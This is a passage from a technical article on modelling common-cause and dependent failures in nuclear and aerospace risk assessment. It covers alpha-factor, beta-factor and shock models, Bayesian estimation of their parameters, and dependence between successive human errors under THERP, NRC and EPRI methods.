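| Combinations of independent failures | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 22% |

The claim of two orders of magnitude is therefore roughly right for the redundant part of the system but too strong for the whole system. As in the Reactor Safety Study, parts without a backup limit how wrong the product rule can be.

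Ignoring common causes would also lead an engineer to improve the wrong part of the system. In the full calculation, adding a second tank removes at most 5% of the risk. Without common causes, it would look like the obvious improvement, because the tank would seem to account for more than three-quarters of the risk.

### Which test schedule the data came from

The result for the pumps depends heavily on the choice of formula. With the same alphas, the non-staggered formula gives a Q₃ of about 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the pumps alone would be as likely to fail as the whole system is in the guidelines' calculation.

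Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, argues that alphas have no definite meaning until someone specifies the test schedule behind them. His example is the failure of emergency diesel generators to start. The US records he uses contain about 145 single failures and one double failure. After he combines these with older data from many kinds of component, α₂ for a pair of generators is 0.0087. Each generator fails to start on 0.22% of demands, so the staggered formula gives a probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ that a shared cause stops both, and the non-staggered formula gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. The product rule gives 4.9 × 10⁻⁶. (In Degonish's own table the non-staggered figure is also 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, but this omits the factor k from his formula, and as a result Q₁ and Q₂ no longer add up to Qₜ.)

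The staggered formula is probably right for diesel generators. US plants test them one at a time, and when one is inoperable, staff must confirm within 24 hours that the other still works. For much other equipment, each plant chooses its own test schedule, so the right formula is less clear.

The choice of formula should depend on the testing schedule at the plants that supplied the data. Stott and colleagues found that NASA analysts were choosing differently in the Constellation programme, a since-cancelled plan to return astronauts to the Moon. Teams responsible for different parts of the spacecraft could each pick the formula that matched how they would test their own hardware, although they all took their alphas from the same nuclear data. Two identical designs could then get different risk estimates. In the three-pump example above, the design with staggered testing would look 2.6 times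 less likely to lose all its pumps, and a manager might choose it because of that.

Stott and colleagues recommend the non-staggered formula for all such work, however engineers test the equipment. They accept that staggering may bring benefits, for example if different people carry out the tests, but want analysts to model those benefits separately. Their rule makes comparisons between designs fair, though not necessarily accurate. If the nuclear data came mostly from staggered tests, the rule overestimates complete failures by a factor approaching two for pairs and three for groups of three. Staggered tests also shorten the time that a shared fault can stay hidden in standby equipment, which the rule does not take into account.

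### The multiple Greek letter model

Fleming and a colleague extended the beta-factor model to partial failures in the early 1980s by adding more parameters of the same kind. In the resulting multiple Greek letter model, β is the probability that the cause of a component's failure also disables at least one other component. If it does, γ is the probability that it disables at least two others, and δ continues the series for larger groups. For three components,

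Q₁ = (1 − β)Qₜ

Q₂ = ½β(1 − γ)Qₜ

Q₃ = βγQₜ

Setting γ to 1 removes the double failures and restores the beta-factor model.

The 90 single, 6 double and 4 triple failures used above contain 114 component failures. Under non-staggered testing, 24 of these belong to shared events, so β is 24/114, or 0.21. Half of the 24 belong to triple events, so γ is 0.5. Q₃ is then 0.21 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.00105, the same as in the alpha-factor calculation. The two models must give the same result because both are ways of writing the basic parameter model.

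The alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models can give different estimates of uncertainty. The 12 component failures in triple events come from only 4 events, so an analyst who treats them as 12 separate observations will underestimate the uncertainty in γ. Alpha factors are estimated from counts of events, which avoids this mistake and is the main statistical reason to prefer them.

### Shock models

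Unlike these parameters, shock models describe, in a simplified way, how a shared failure comes about. In 1967 the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin proposed a model in which every possible set of components has its own source of shocks. Shocks from each source arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and each one destroys every component in the set. The sources are independent, so all the dependence between components comes from the shocks they share.

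A model with a separate rate for every set of components is very general, but it needs 7 rates for three components and 255 for eight. If the m components are interchangeable, all sets of the same size can have the same rate, which leaves only m rates. For rare failures, the result is practically the basic parameter model.

The binomial failure rate model, which William Vesely derived from Marshall and Olkin's model in 1977, has only three parameters for a group of any size. Components fail independently at one rate. Shocks strike the whole group at another rate, and each component then fails with probability p, independently of the others. The number of components a shock disables therefore follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses.

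The saving in parameters depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that every shock has the same p, whether it is a slightly humid room or a flood. The second is that components fail independently of one another once a shock has struck. Corwin Atwood's version relaxes the first assumption by adding "lethal" shocks that always disable the whole group.

In *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA*, Picoco and Rychkov (2024) converted alpha factors for four emergency diesel generators into the parameters of Atwood's model. Each generator fails about 1,180 times per million hours of running, and the alpha factors for two, three and four failures are 0.0071, 0.0046 and 0.0015. These values correspond to 87 non-lethal shocks and 2 lethal shocks per million hours. Each generator has a 49% chance of failing in a non-lethal shock.

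Nobody can count the shocks directly because, as Stott and colleagues point out, a shock that disables nothing leaves no record. With these parameters, about 7% of the non-lethal shocks would disable no generator. Another 26% would disable just one, and the failure report would look like one for an independent fault.

Picoco and Rychkov wanted a shock model because it can spread failures over time. A standard PRA usually assumes that all the failures happen at the start of an accident, which is normally the worst case. In their simulation, a shock makes the generators more likely to fail during the rest of a 24-hour mission instead of stopping them at once, so one generator may run for hours after another has stopped. They simulated ten million missions and recovered the original alphas to within about 4%. The match confirms that the program and the conversion work, but it is not evidence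 that real failures follow the model.

### When the models disagree

The diesel generators show how much the results depend on the choice of model when the data are the same. The table gives the expected number of common-cause events per million hours. The binomial failure rate model in the third column includes the same non-lethal shocks as Atwood's model but no lethal shocks. The beta factor is 0.033, which is the fraction of component failures that belong to shared events of any size.

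| Generators that fail | Alpha factors, or Atwood's model | Binomial failure rate | Beta factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two | 61 | 59 | 39 |
| At least three | 28 | 26 | 39 |
| All four | 7.1 | 5.1 | 39 |

The beta-factor model leaves out partial failures, so it overestimates the loss of all four generators by a factor of 5.5. For a plant that needs three of the four, it underestimates common-cause failures by about a third. The other models give similar results. The alpha-factor model and Atwood's model are bound to agree exactly, because the conversion solves four equations for four unknowns.

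They give different predictions for a larger group. Suppose a plant had eight such generators, exposed to the same shocks. In Atwood's model, common causes would disable all eight 2.3 times per million hours. Without lethal shocks, the rate would be 0.3. Adding more generators would reduce the second rate towards zero, but the first would never fall below 2 per million hours, the rate of lethal shocks. An analyst can't use the alphas for a group of four to predict failures in a group of eight without adding an assumption of this sort.

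The data are of little help in choosing between the models. The rate of lethal shocks is the total rate of complete failures (7.1) minus the rate that ordinary shocks explain (5.1). If the true total were 30% lower, the model would not need lethal shocks. Complete failures of four generators are the rarest events in the records, so a 30% error in their rate would not be surprising. An engineer who wants to know whether an eighth generator is worth having therefore gets an answer that depends mostly on the form of the model.

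Some causes are more likely than others to disable several components at once, a difference that lethal shocks represent only crudely. Ordinary alphas don't capture it, because they are averaged over every cause in the data. The causal alpha factor method, which Wishart and colleagues review, uses separate alphas for each cause. If debris from the cooling-water intake has just stopped one of two pumps, an analyst who uses the average alpha will underestimate the danger to the other by a factor of about ten, according to their estimates for extreme environmental stress. The drawback is that each cause's alphas must be estimated from records that contain few shared failures even when all the causes are combined.

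## Estimating dependence from few events and expert judgement

Analysts have to make several judgements before they can add a failure report to counts such as 90 single failures, 6 double and 4 triple. The table shows the steps from a plant's report to the alpha factors.

| Step | What it settles | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Whether the report describes a common-cause event | Judgement |
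| Damage scores | How close each component came to failing | Judgement |
| Timing score | Whether the failures were close enough together | Fixed rule, with an assumed mission time |
| Shared-cause score | How sure the analyst is that there was one cause | Judgement |
| Impact vector | How many components to count as failed | Arithmetic |
| Applicability factor | Whether the event could happen at the plant under study | Judgement |
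| Mapping | How many would have failed in a group of another size | Arithmetic for smaller groups, judgement for larger ones |
| Alpha factors | What fraction of events involve k components | Arithmetic |

### Impact vectors

Suppose that one of two standby pumps fails a test because of a worn bearing. The other pump passes its next test but runs roughly in the one after, and technicians find similar wear. This could be one shared failure, two separate failures or a failure of the first pump alone. The analyst assigns a probability to each possible number of failed components, rather than choosing one, and records the probabilities as an impact vector.

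The first pump gets a damage score of 1. The analyst thinks the second pump would have failed in half of real emergencies, so it gets 0.5. Because the second pump worked once between the two findings, the timing score is 0.5. The analyst is certain that both problems had the same cause, so the shared-cause score is 1. Multiplying the timing and shared-cause scores gives 0.5, which serves as the probability that this was a single common-cause event.

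- If it was, it disabled both pumps with probability 0.5 and only the first pump otherwise. This adds 0.25 of a double failure and 0.25 of a single one.
- If it was not, the pumps had separate problems, which add 0.5 and 0.25 of a single failure.

The event adds 1.0 to the count of single failures and 0.25 to the count of double failures. Since each double failure involves two components, that makes 1.5 component failures, equal to the sum of the damage scores.

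If the analyst had scored the second pump's damage at 0.1, the event would have added only 0.05 of a double failure. Double failures are rare enough in the records that a few such scores can largely determine α₂. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes the checks on the US database. Two data analysts review every event, a PRA analyst looks for inconsistencies, and experts from outside the laboratory do the final review. Even with these checks, the paper concludes that identifying and scoring events depends on engineering judgement.

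### Moving events between plants and group sizes

To make an estimate for a particular plant, an analyst multiplies each impact vector by an applicability factor between 0 and 1. In one case, an analyst gave a factor of zero to an event in which clams had fouled another plant's pumps, because the plant under study used different water.

With 90 single failures and 5 double ones, removing one double failure lowers α₂ from 0.053 to 0.043. The analyst should also remove any single failures that clams caused, or the ratio will be too low. The other plant's water may contain something else that fouls pumps, which is harder to correct for. Analysts can easily strike out hazards that their plant lacks but may find no record of those that only their plant has, so applicability factors are more likely to lower an estimate than to raise it.

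Events also come from groups of different sizes. Analysts can convert an event to a smaller group by counting the possible outcomes. For example, if two of four similar pumps failed, there are six equally likely pairs to consider. Both pumps failed in one of these pairs, only one pump failed in four of them, and neither failed in the remaining pair.

To apply an event from a small group of pumps to a larger one, analysts have to guess whether the additional pumps would also have failed. They assume that each would have failed with probability ρ, as in the binomial failure rate model. If a shared cause disabled both pumps of a pair, it would have disabled all of a group of four with probability ρ², and all of a group of eight with probability ρ⁶. According to Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, the recommended maximum for ρ was originally 0.85, which analysts later found very conservative, and the 2003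 update of the US estimates lowered it to 0.5. With ρ at its maximum, this change lowers the estimated chance of losing all four pumps from 72% to 25%, and of losing all eight from 38% to 1.6%.

### Scoring β without failure data

For a new design there may be no relevant events. In 1987 R. A. Humphreys of Rolls-Royce and Associates published a way to estimate β from a system's defences against shared failures. An analyst grades eight features from A (worst) to E (best), with A+ and B+ available for one of them, and looks up the points for each grade. Reliability engineers chose the weights by how important they thought each feature was.

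*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to eight identical processors in a reactor's shutdown system. The table shows the points available and the paper's grades for the hardware.

| Feature | Points for A | Points for E | Grade given | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | 1,800 | 6 | B+ | 212 |
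| Separation | 2,400 | 8 | E | 8 |
| Understanding of the design | 1,800 | 6 | A | 1,800 |
| Analysis | 1,800 | 6 | D | 25 |
| Human–machine interface | 3,000 | 10 | C | 173 |
| Safety culture | 1,500 | 5 | E | 5 |
| Control of the environment | 1,800 | 6 | D | 25 |
| Environmental tests | 1,200 | 4 | C | 69 |
| **Total** | **15,300** | **51** | | **2,317** |

Dividing the total by 51,000 gives β:

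β = 2,317 / 51,000 ≈ 0.045

Straight As would give 0.3 and straight Es 0.001.

One full grade changes the points for a feature by a factor of about four, so the worst grades dominate the total. Here the A for understanding accounts for 78% of the points. If a second analyst gave it a B, β would fall to 0.019. If engineers instead raised the other seven features to E, β would still be 0.036. The method can therefore be used to identify clearly what to improve, but whether the result is correct depends on the weights.

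There is little evidence that they are. Humphreys chose the points so that β would stay within the range of published values. The result of 0.045 is close to the 0.02 to 0.04 implied by recent US data on pairs of components, but a scale designed to cover the published values will often produce a plausible one. Tyrväinen (2024), of the Finnish research centre VTT, calculated common-cause probabilities for the same hardware with scores of this kind and with alpha factors. The scores mostly gave slightly smaller probabilities than the alpha factors, though this depended on the assumptions. The similarity is reassuring about the general size of the scores, but the study did not compare either set of estimates with observed failures.

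The method was also designed for hardware, so Bao and colleagues changed the weights for software and widened the range of β to between 0.001 and 0.999. The software in the eight processors gets a β of 0.429 for failures that affect all eight and a β of 0.568 for failures that affect the two processors in one division of the system. Together these account for 99.7% of each processor's software failures. Slightly worse grades would have brought the total above 100%, which is impossible. The high total comes largely from weights that the researchers describe as a preliminary solution, although a high figure makes sense for identical programs.

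### The Ispra benchmark

Given this much room for judgement, analysts might reach different answers about the same equipment. In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, organised a series of exercises to find out how uncertain such assessments were. Poucet (1991), in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, lists four exercises, covering system reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability and accident sequences.

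Ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in West Germany for the common-cause exercise. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes how they worked on the same problems in identifying, modelling and quantifying dependent failures, and then compared their results.

In *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), the German reactor builder Kraftwerk Union reported on its part in the exercise. It warned that analysts can make two types of error when they apply data from one system to another with a different degree of redundancy, and that either error leads to extremely pessimistic results. Applying a β measured on pairs to a group of four would also be too pessimistic.

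The main remedy appears to have been agreement about the data. This exercise was presumably the European one behind the IAEA's view that consistent data matter more than the choice of model. *Nordic/German Working Group on Common cause Failure analysis*, a later comparison published by SKI, then Sweden's nuclear regulator, similarly found that the interpretation of the data mattered significantly.

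Teams that use consistent data reach similar results, but their agreement is weak evidence that the results are accurate. If ten teams use the same impact vectors, an error in the scoring affects all ten results.

### Generic priors and Bayesian updating

Even when events are scored carefully, many counts are zero. *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) discusses a group of four components with 36 recorded failure events, of which 35 involved one component and one involved two. Taken literally, these records would mean that three or four components never fail together.

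Analysts avoid this by starting from a prior, a distribution that represents what they believed before seeing the records. The usual prior for alpha factors works like a stock of s imaginary events, of which a fraction tₖ involved k components. Bayesian updating adds these to the nₖ real events of each size, out of N in total, so the new estimate is

αₖ = (nₖ + s·tₖ) / (N + s)

When s is large, real events change the estimate slowly. The table shows how the estimates from the 36 events vary with the prior. The "expert" priors assume that 95% of events are single, 3% double, 1.5% triple and 0.5% quadruple, while the uniform prior treats all four sizes as equally likely.

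| Prior | α₂ | α₃ | α₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert, s = 2 | 0.028 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Expert, s = 10 | 0.028 | 0.0033 | 0.0011 |
| Uniform, s = 4 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The estimates of α₂ differ by less than a factor of two, but those of α₄ differ by a factor of almost 100. The least certain parameter is often the most important, because most safety systems have redundancy so that they fail only when several components do.

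A prior can also come from data on other equipment. The US "generic" priors pool events from many kinds of component and map them all to each group size. Analysts then update the prior with data for a particular component, such as diesel generators. This method uses every available event, but it assumes that failures of strainers, for example, are informative about failures of generators.

Analysts also have to judge which years of data to include. According to Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, the 2003 update of the US estimates used data from 1985 onwards, the 2005 and 2007 updates started in 1991, and those from 2009 onwards started in 1997. Each change excluded a period when common-cause events were more frequent. This makes the estimates more relevant to current plants but leaves fewer events to estimate from, since more than four-fifths of the events recorded from 1980 to 2005 took place before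 1997.

### Current US estimates

The latest estimates use data from 2006 to 2020. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, show how quickly the supply of events is shrinking:

| Period | Common-cause events per year | Complete events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 32.8 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 21.2 | 4.6 |
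| 2007–2011 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

The last row includes only two complete events, for all types of equipment at all US plants. Two events in four years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 16 years to nearly two a year. The decline doesn't show that alpha factors have fallen, since these also depend on the number of single failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues expect estimation to become harder and think it may need a new method.

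One way Idaho National Laboratory has tried to make better use of the events it has is to replace the generic prior with separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and other components. The prior alpha factors for pumps and generators are about 40–70% lower than the generic ones, while those for valves are 20–100% higher and those for strainers about two to three times higher. Updating with actual failures narrows these differences but does not remove them. The final estimates for pumps and generators are still 10–70% lower than with the generic prior. These differences suggest that the generic prior combined types of equipment that should be treated separately.

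The other change is to estimate the alphas for each cause, which the causal alpha factor method requires. The nuclear industry wanted these estimates. When a plant breaks a rule and a component fails, NRC analysts estimate how much the lapse increased the risk, including the chance that similar components would have failed too. Plant operators objected that the average alpha includes causes unrelated to the lapse.

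For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the average α₂ for a pair is 0.0107, so about one failure event in 93 disables both. The figure is 0.0152 for design causes, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0347 for environmental causes. If a pump fails because of human error, using the average instead of the human-error figure roughly halves the estimated chance that its twin has failed as well. Operators who asked for cause-based alphas will therefore sometimes get a higher estimate than the average would give.

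These estimates are less reliable than the averages. An estimate's error factor is the ratio of its 95th percentile to its median. Wishart and colleagues found that this factor is above 20 for about a quarter of the entries and above 10,000 for 5%. They consider an alpha with an error factor above 20 effectively undetermined and want it removed from the tables. For analysts who still need the parameter, they suggest expert elicitation, which uses judgement in place of scarce data.

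Differences in how carefully analysts investigate failures may also distort the comparison between causes. Of the failures with unknown causes in the database, about 438 are single failures and only two are common-cause events. Wishart and colleagues suspect that analysts spend more time looking for the cause of a shared failure. If so, many single failures that belong under design or human error are recorded as "unknown", and the alphas for the known causes are too high.

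The laboratory's staff prefer the component-specific priors for now. Ma, Zhang and colleagues point out that the cause-based estimates still mix dissimilar components, and the database's cause categories often fail to match the lapses the NRC has to judge. The next update, planned for 2026 with data from 2011 to 2025, was to use component-specific priors.

### Reporting a range

If the choice of prior changes the result this much, an analyst can use a set of priors and report the lowest and highest estimates. Troffaes and colleagues propose this "robust" Bayesian approach. In their example, the analyst lets s vary from 1 to 10 and sets only an upper limit of 0.005 on the prior value of α₄. After the 36 events, the estimates of α₄ range from 0 to 0.0011.

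They suggest choosing the limits on s by considering hypothetical evidence. The upper limit is the number of single failures that would persuade the analyst to halve the highest credible probability of a multiple failure. The lower limit is the number of multiple failures that would persuade the analyst to halve the lowest credible probability of a single failure. Engineers can estimate these numbers more easily than they can describe a probability distribution.

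The range covers only the uncertainty that the analyst builds into it. The uniform prior's estimate of 0.025 is more than 20 times the top of this range, because the limit of 0.005 excludes that prior. An analyst who was unsure about the limit would have to report a much wider range.

The range also leaves out ordinary statistical uncertainty, as another example from Troffaes and colleagues shows. In this example, which uses invented but realistic figures, two power lines supplying a group of customers failed together three times in 12 years. After combining these failures with national statistics, they estimate between 0.19 and 0.24 double failures a year. This range shows only how the expected rate varies with the choice of prior. The three events alone are compatible with rates from about 0.05 to 0.7 a year, so a reader who took 0.19 to 0.24 as the full uncertainty would be overconfident.

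### Applying the ratios elsewhere

An alpha or beta factor from industry records is useful only if the plant under study has a similar ratio of shared to single failures. O'Connor and Mosleh list this assumption among the limitations of all such models. If a plant's pumps fail twice as often as the industry average because of a defect that affects one pump at a time, applying the average ratio doubles the estimated probability of a shared failure, even though the defect does not make shared failures more likely.

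Measuring the ratio at the plant itself would take far too long. If a shared cause disables both pumps in a pair on one occasion in 1,000 and technicians test the pair monthly, they will find about one such failure every 80 years. Even one country's plants may provide too few events. The *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, run by the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency, therefore pools events from several countries with similar technology. Pooling provides more events, but the plants vary more in design and maintenance, so it is harder to judge which events apply to a given plant.

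O'Connor and Mosleh propose adjusting the ratio to what the components share. In their example, which uses invented data, two pumps that share an installation procedure, a maintenance team and a location would have an α₂ of 0.04. It would be 0.039 if they shared only the team and the location, and 0.001 if they shared only the procedure. An engineer could use such figures to compare the benefit of separate rooms with that of separate crews. The method still assumes that the ratio for each cause carries over from one plant to another.

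The assumption is even weaker for spacecraft, whose alpha factors often come from nuclear plant data. The plants' test schedules affect the alpha factors as well as the choice of formula. Stott and colleagues show that if the plants staggered their tests, analysts should divide each count nₖ by k before calculating the fractions. For the 90 single, 6 double and 4 triple failures, this lowers α₃ from 0.04 to 0.014.

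Spacecraft also differ from power plants in how they are maintained. Maintenance was the coupling factor in nearly half of the common-cause events at US plants from 1980 to 2007. Nobody maintains a space probe after launch, so that part of the ratio might be too high. On the other hand, nobody can inspect the probe's second unit after the first has failed, and at plants such inspections often reveal a shared defect before it does harm.

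The reply is that spacecraft analysts rarely have better data, and that even a poorly fitting nuclear ratio is usually a better guess than the ratio of zero implied by the product rule.

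## Dependence between successive human errors

The beta-factor and alpha-factor models treat the components in a group as interchangeable, so the order of failure does not matter. This simplification is reasonable for machines that run side by side. But people usually work on one machine at a time, so their errors have an order.

Samanta and Mitra built a separate model for dependent human errors, such as those of an operator who tests three feedwater pumps in turn and leaves their valves closed. An operator who fails to reopen the first pump's valves may have misunderstood the procedure, which makes the same mistake more likely at the second and third pumps. An error that starts at the second pump can carry over to the third but not back to the first, whose valves are already open, so all three pumps can end up blocked only if the errors begin with the first. By contrast, when a pump breaks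 down and damages its neighbours, the damage can start at any pump.

An earlier error can influence a later one, but not the reverse. Finding a later error is still evidence of an earlier one, so an inspector who finds the third pump's valves closed has good reason to check the second's. The first error does not always cause the later ones. In the Eastern case, all the errors came from one earlier assumption. The chain rule covers both situations because it requires only the probability of each error given the earlier ones.

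### The THERP levels

Analysts often take these conditional probabilities from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. N is the probability of an error in a step considered by itself. If the previous step went wrong, the probability becomes one of five values. The last two columns apply the formulas to steps that each have a 1% chance of error.

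| Dependence | Probability of the next error | If N = 0.01 | Three errors in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.0595 | 0.000035 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.151 | 0.00023 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.0026 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

At low dependence, for example, the probability of three errors is 0.01 × 0.0595 × 0.0595, or about 0.000035, which is 35 times the probability for independent errors. At high dependence, it is about 2,550 times the probability for independent errors.

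Each formula is a weighted average of 1 and N. Low dependence is equivalent to assuming that the second error is certain to follow the first one time in 20 and has its usual probability, N, the rest of the time. Making each step more reliable therefore helps less than it would if errors were independent. If N falls from 0.01 to 0.001, three successive errors become 1,000 times less likely under independence, but only about 14 times less likely at low dependence.

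THERP accounts only for the step immediately before. Samanta and Mitra argue that a third error should be more likely after two errors in a row than after one, so they apply the weighted average again at each step, starting from the previous result. With a weight of 1/20, the probability of the third error rises to 0.107, and the probability of all three errors is 0.000063, nearly twice the THERP figure.

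Herberger and Boring (2016) object in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that the THERP formulas can break the laws of probability. In their example, the first event has a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.04. Complete dependence implies that both happen 70% of the time, but they can't happen together more often than the rarer event, which happens 4% of the time. The contradiction disappears if N means the probability of an error after a correct step, as it does in Samanta and Mitra's model. The overall probability of the second error is then higher than N, because it includes the occasions when the first step went wrong. If the first error's probability and N are both 1%, the overall probability of the second error at high dependence is about 1.5%.

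Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the five levels leave out negative dependence, as when an operator who has failed to start one pump takes more care with the next.

### Choosing a level

Guidance that the NRC published in 2005 tells analysts which links between two actions to look for:

- The same people are responsible for both.
- The actions are close together in time, so a mistaken view of the situation could persist.
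- They depend on the same or related procedures and cues, such as alarms.
- They are similar and take place in or near the same location, or under similar conditions.
- The decision about one could influence the decision about the other.

If nearly all of the factors that can link successive errors apply, the NRC recommends that analysts assume very high or complete dependence. If only one or two apply, analysts have to judge how strong the effect is.

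Many US plants use software from EPRI that arranges similar questions in a decision tree. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) describes how it works. The tree begins with whether the same crew carries out both actions and whether the actions share cues, then covers timing, staffing, location and stress. Each path ends at one of the THERP dependence levels.

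Checks need the same treatment, because a failed check is another error in the sequence. Suppose a technician leaves a valve closed 1% of the time and a colleague who checks the work misses 10% of these errors. If the two errors are independent, the valve stays closed once in 1,000 times. If the colleague relies on the same misleading label, high dependence may be more realistic. Under high dependence, the colleague misses 55% of the errors, and the valve stays closed 5.5 times in 1,000.

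### Evidence for the numbers

EPRI acknowledges that all the common methods for estimating human error rely partly on expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann meant their dependence levels for successive tasks within one process, but analysts now also apply them to separate actions during an accident. Analysts use the same values whether the operators misunderstood what was happening or made a slip while carrying out a correct decision, although a misunderstanding seems more likely to affect the next action.

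Samanta and Mitra had data on 111 errors in testing, calibration and setting that US plants had reported. Of these, 95 affected one channel of equipment, 11 affected two, 2 affected three, 2 affected four and 1 affected seventeen. So 16 of the 111 errors (about 14%) affected at least two channels, 5 of those 16 (31%) affected at least three, and 3 of those 5 (60%) affected at least four. These rising percentages fit the idea that each repetition makes another more likely, but they would also appear if there were two kinds of error, slips that affect one channel and misunderstandings that affect every channel the operator works on.

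For pairs of channels, Samanta and Mitra estimated a weight of about 0.2, and they put the comparable figure for hardware at about 0.1. The 0.2 estimate lies between THERP's moderate level (1/7) and its high level (1/2), so the low level, with a weight of 0.05, looks too optimistic for one operator doing the same job twice in a row. They did not know how many tests had gone well and had to assume an error rate of 1%, but this assumption has little effect on the estimate for pairs.

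Samanta and Mitra's results for larger groups are less convincing. Their estimated weight rises to 0.3 for three channels and 0.4 for four, so the calculated chance of losing every channel is 0.0021 with two, 0.0016 with three and 0.0021 with four. They inferred that a fourth channel may bring no benefit. But all four channels cannot fail more often than the first three, unless the fourth somehow makes the operator more careless with the others. They drew all three estimates from the same reports but left out the larger events for the smaller groups, which probably explains much of the apparent rise in dependence.

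These errors also happened during routine work, so they are weaker evidence about how a crew would respond to an emergency, when alarms are sounding and colleagues may notice a mistake.

### A minimum joint probability

An analyst who treats three 1% errors as independent gets a joint probability of one in a million. PRA software discards accident sequences whose frequency falls below a threshold, so it may drop a sequence before anyone has asked whether the errors in it are linked. The NRC's guidance therefore suggests a minimum of about one in 100,000 for the combined probability of all the human errors in one sequence, unless the analyst can justify a lower figure.

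The NRC justifies the minimum on the grounds that analysts can seldom rule out every cause their models omit, such as a heart attack in the control room. Like the ONR's cut-off for redundant equipment, the minimum allows for causes that nobody has identified or modelled. In the example of three 1% errors, it raises the result for zero dependence tenfold but does not affect the result for low dependence, which is already above the minimum. The minimum therefore matters most when analysts have judged errors to be independent, or when a sequence contains many errors.

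Many analysts have treated the suggested minimum as an absolute limit. EPRI reports that this distorted some of the NRC's own assessments of plant problems, especially those that arose while a reactor was shut down, when safety depends heavily on operators. Applying the minimum moved some findings out of the very low risk category.

Presley, Parry and colleagues explain in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (2016) that a minimum can also count the same cause twice. Suppose two sequences start with the same event and each contains three human errors, two of which they share. If the analyst assigns 0.00001 to each set of errors, the total is 0.00002. But if the unmodelled cause is a heart attack that would produce both sets, the total should still be 0.00001. A fixed minimum can also give the same probability to a sequence with two or three chances to recover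 and one with four or five, which hides the benefit of the extra chances. Because the minimum represents unspecified causes, it doesn't show plant managers what to improve.

Presley and colleagues write that neither 0.00001 nor 0.000001, which some later guidance allows, has a particular technical basis as the minimum probability for a combination of errors. Both are convenient because they match thresholds that regulators use in decisions, but this also means that a decision can depend on an arbitrary number. When EPRI surveyed six US utilities, three applied no minimum to combinations of errors. The others used minimums from 0.00001 down to 0.0000005, with the lower values mostly for accidents that give operators many hours to respond.

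Presley and colleagues recommend leaving the minimum out of the main calculation and adding it afterwards as a test. If adding the minimum would change the decision, analysts should examine the sequences responsible and check whether anything could plausibly defeat all the actions in them. To avoid losing sequences, analysts first run the model with very high error probabilities and note every combination that appears.

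### EPRI's search for credible causes

In 2025 EPRI published a method called Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms, which starts with the possible causes of dependence. In *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) contrast it with the usual procedure, in which analysts extract thousands or tens of thousands of combinations of errors from the model and assess the dependence in each.

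In the new method, analysts group actions that serve the same safety function or operate the same support system. For each group, they write a "narrative" of how one failure, usually of understanding, could defeat every action in it. They adjust the groups until they can treat each as independent of the others, for instance because a new crew has taken over or an action has succeeded in between. They then add the shared failure to the fault tree as an event that can defeat any action in the group, just as a common-cause event can disable any of several pumps.

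Analysts estimate the probability of a shared failure in one of two ways. If the actions are similar enough, they take the probability that operators will fail to recognise the need for each action, and use the lowest. Otherwise they assess the shared failure directly, using the same method as for a single error.

Thornsbury and colleagues analyze a group of seven actions that protect the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps. Operators have between 10 and 30 minutes for each. The analysts found no set of instruments or procedural step whose failure would mislead the operators about all seven, and several alarms would warn of the danger. The remaining possibility was that the crew would concentrate on the wrong problem, as happened during a fire at the H. B. Robinson plant, where operators neglected seal cooling. The analysts assigned this a standard probability of 0.0005, while the simpler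 approach gave 0.00014.

The THERP formulas give very different probabilities for the same actions, depending on the level of dependence. The table uses the error probabilities from the example and covers the case where the operators miss all seven actions, in order of their deadlines.

| Method | Probability that all seven fail |
|---|---|
| THERP, zero dependence | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| THERP, low | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
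| THERP, moderate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| THERP, high | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| EPRI, lowest single probability | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| EPRI, direct assessment | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The close match between the high-dependence result and EPRI's direct assessment is largely a coincidence. At high dependence, each further action roughly halves the result, so an eighth action would lower it to about 0.0003. EPRI's figure would stay the same if the crew's mistake defeated the eighth action too, just as extra pumps do not reduce the shared term in the beta-factor model. EPRI's approach is more realistic when one misunderstanding causes all the errors. THERP's levels may suit slips better, since an operator can recover from a slip before the next step.

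The NRC took a similar approach in a general method it issued in 2021. Analysts work out how the failure of one action changes the conditions for later ones, and which kinds of mistake those conditions make more likely.

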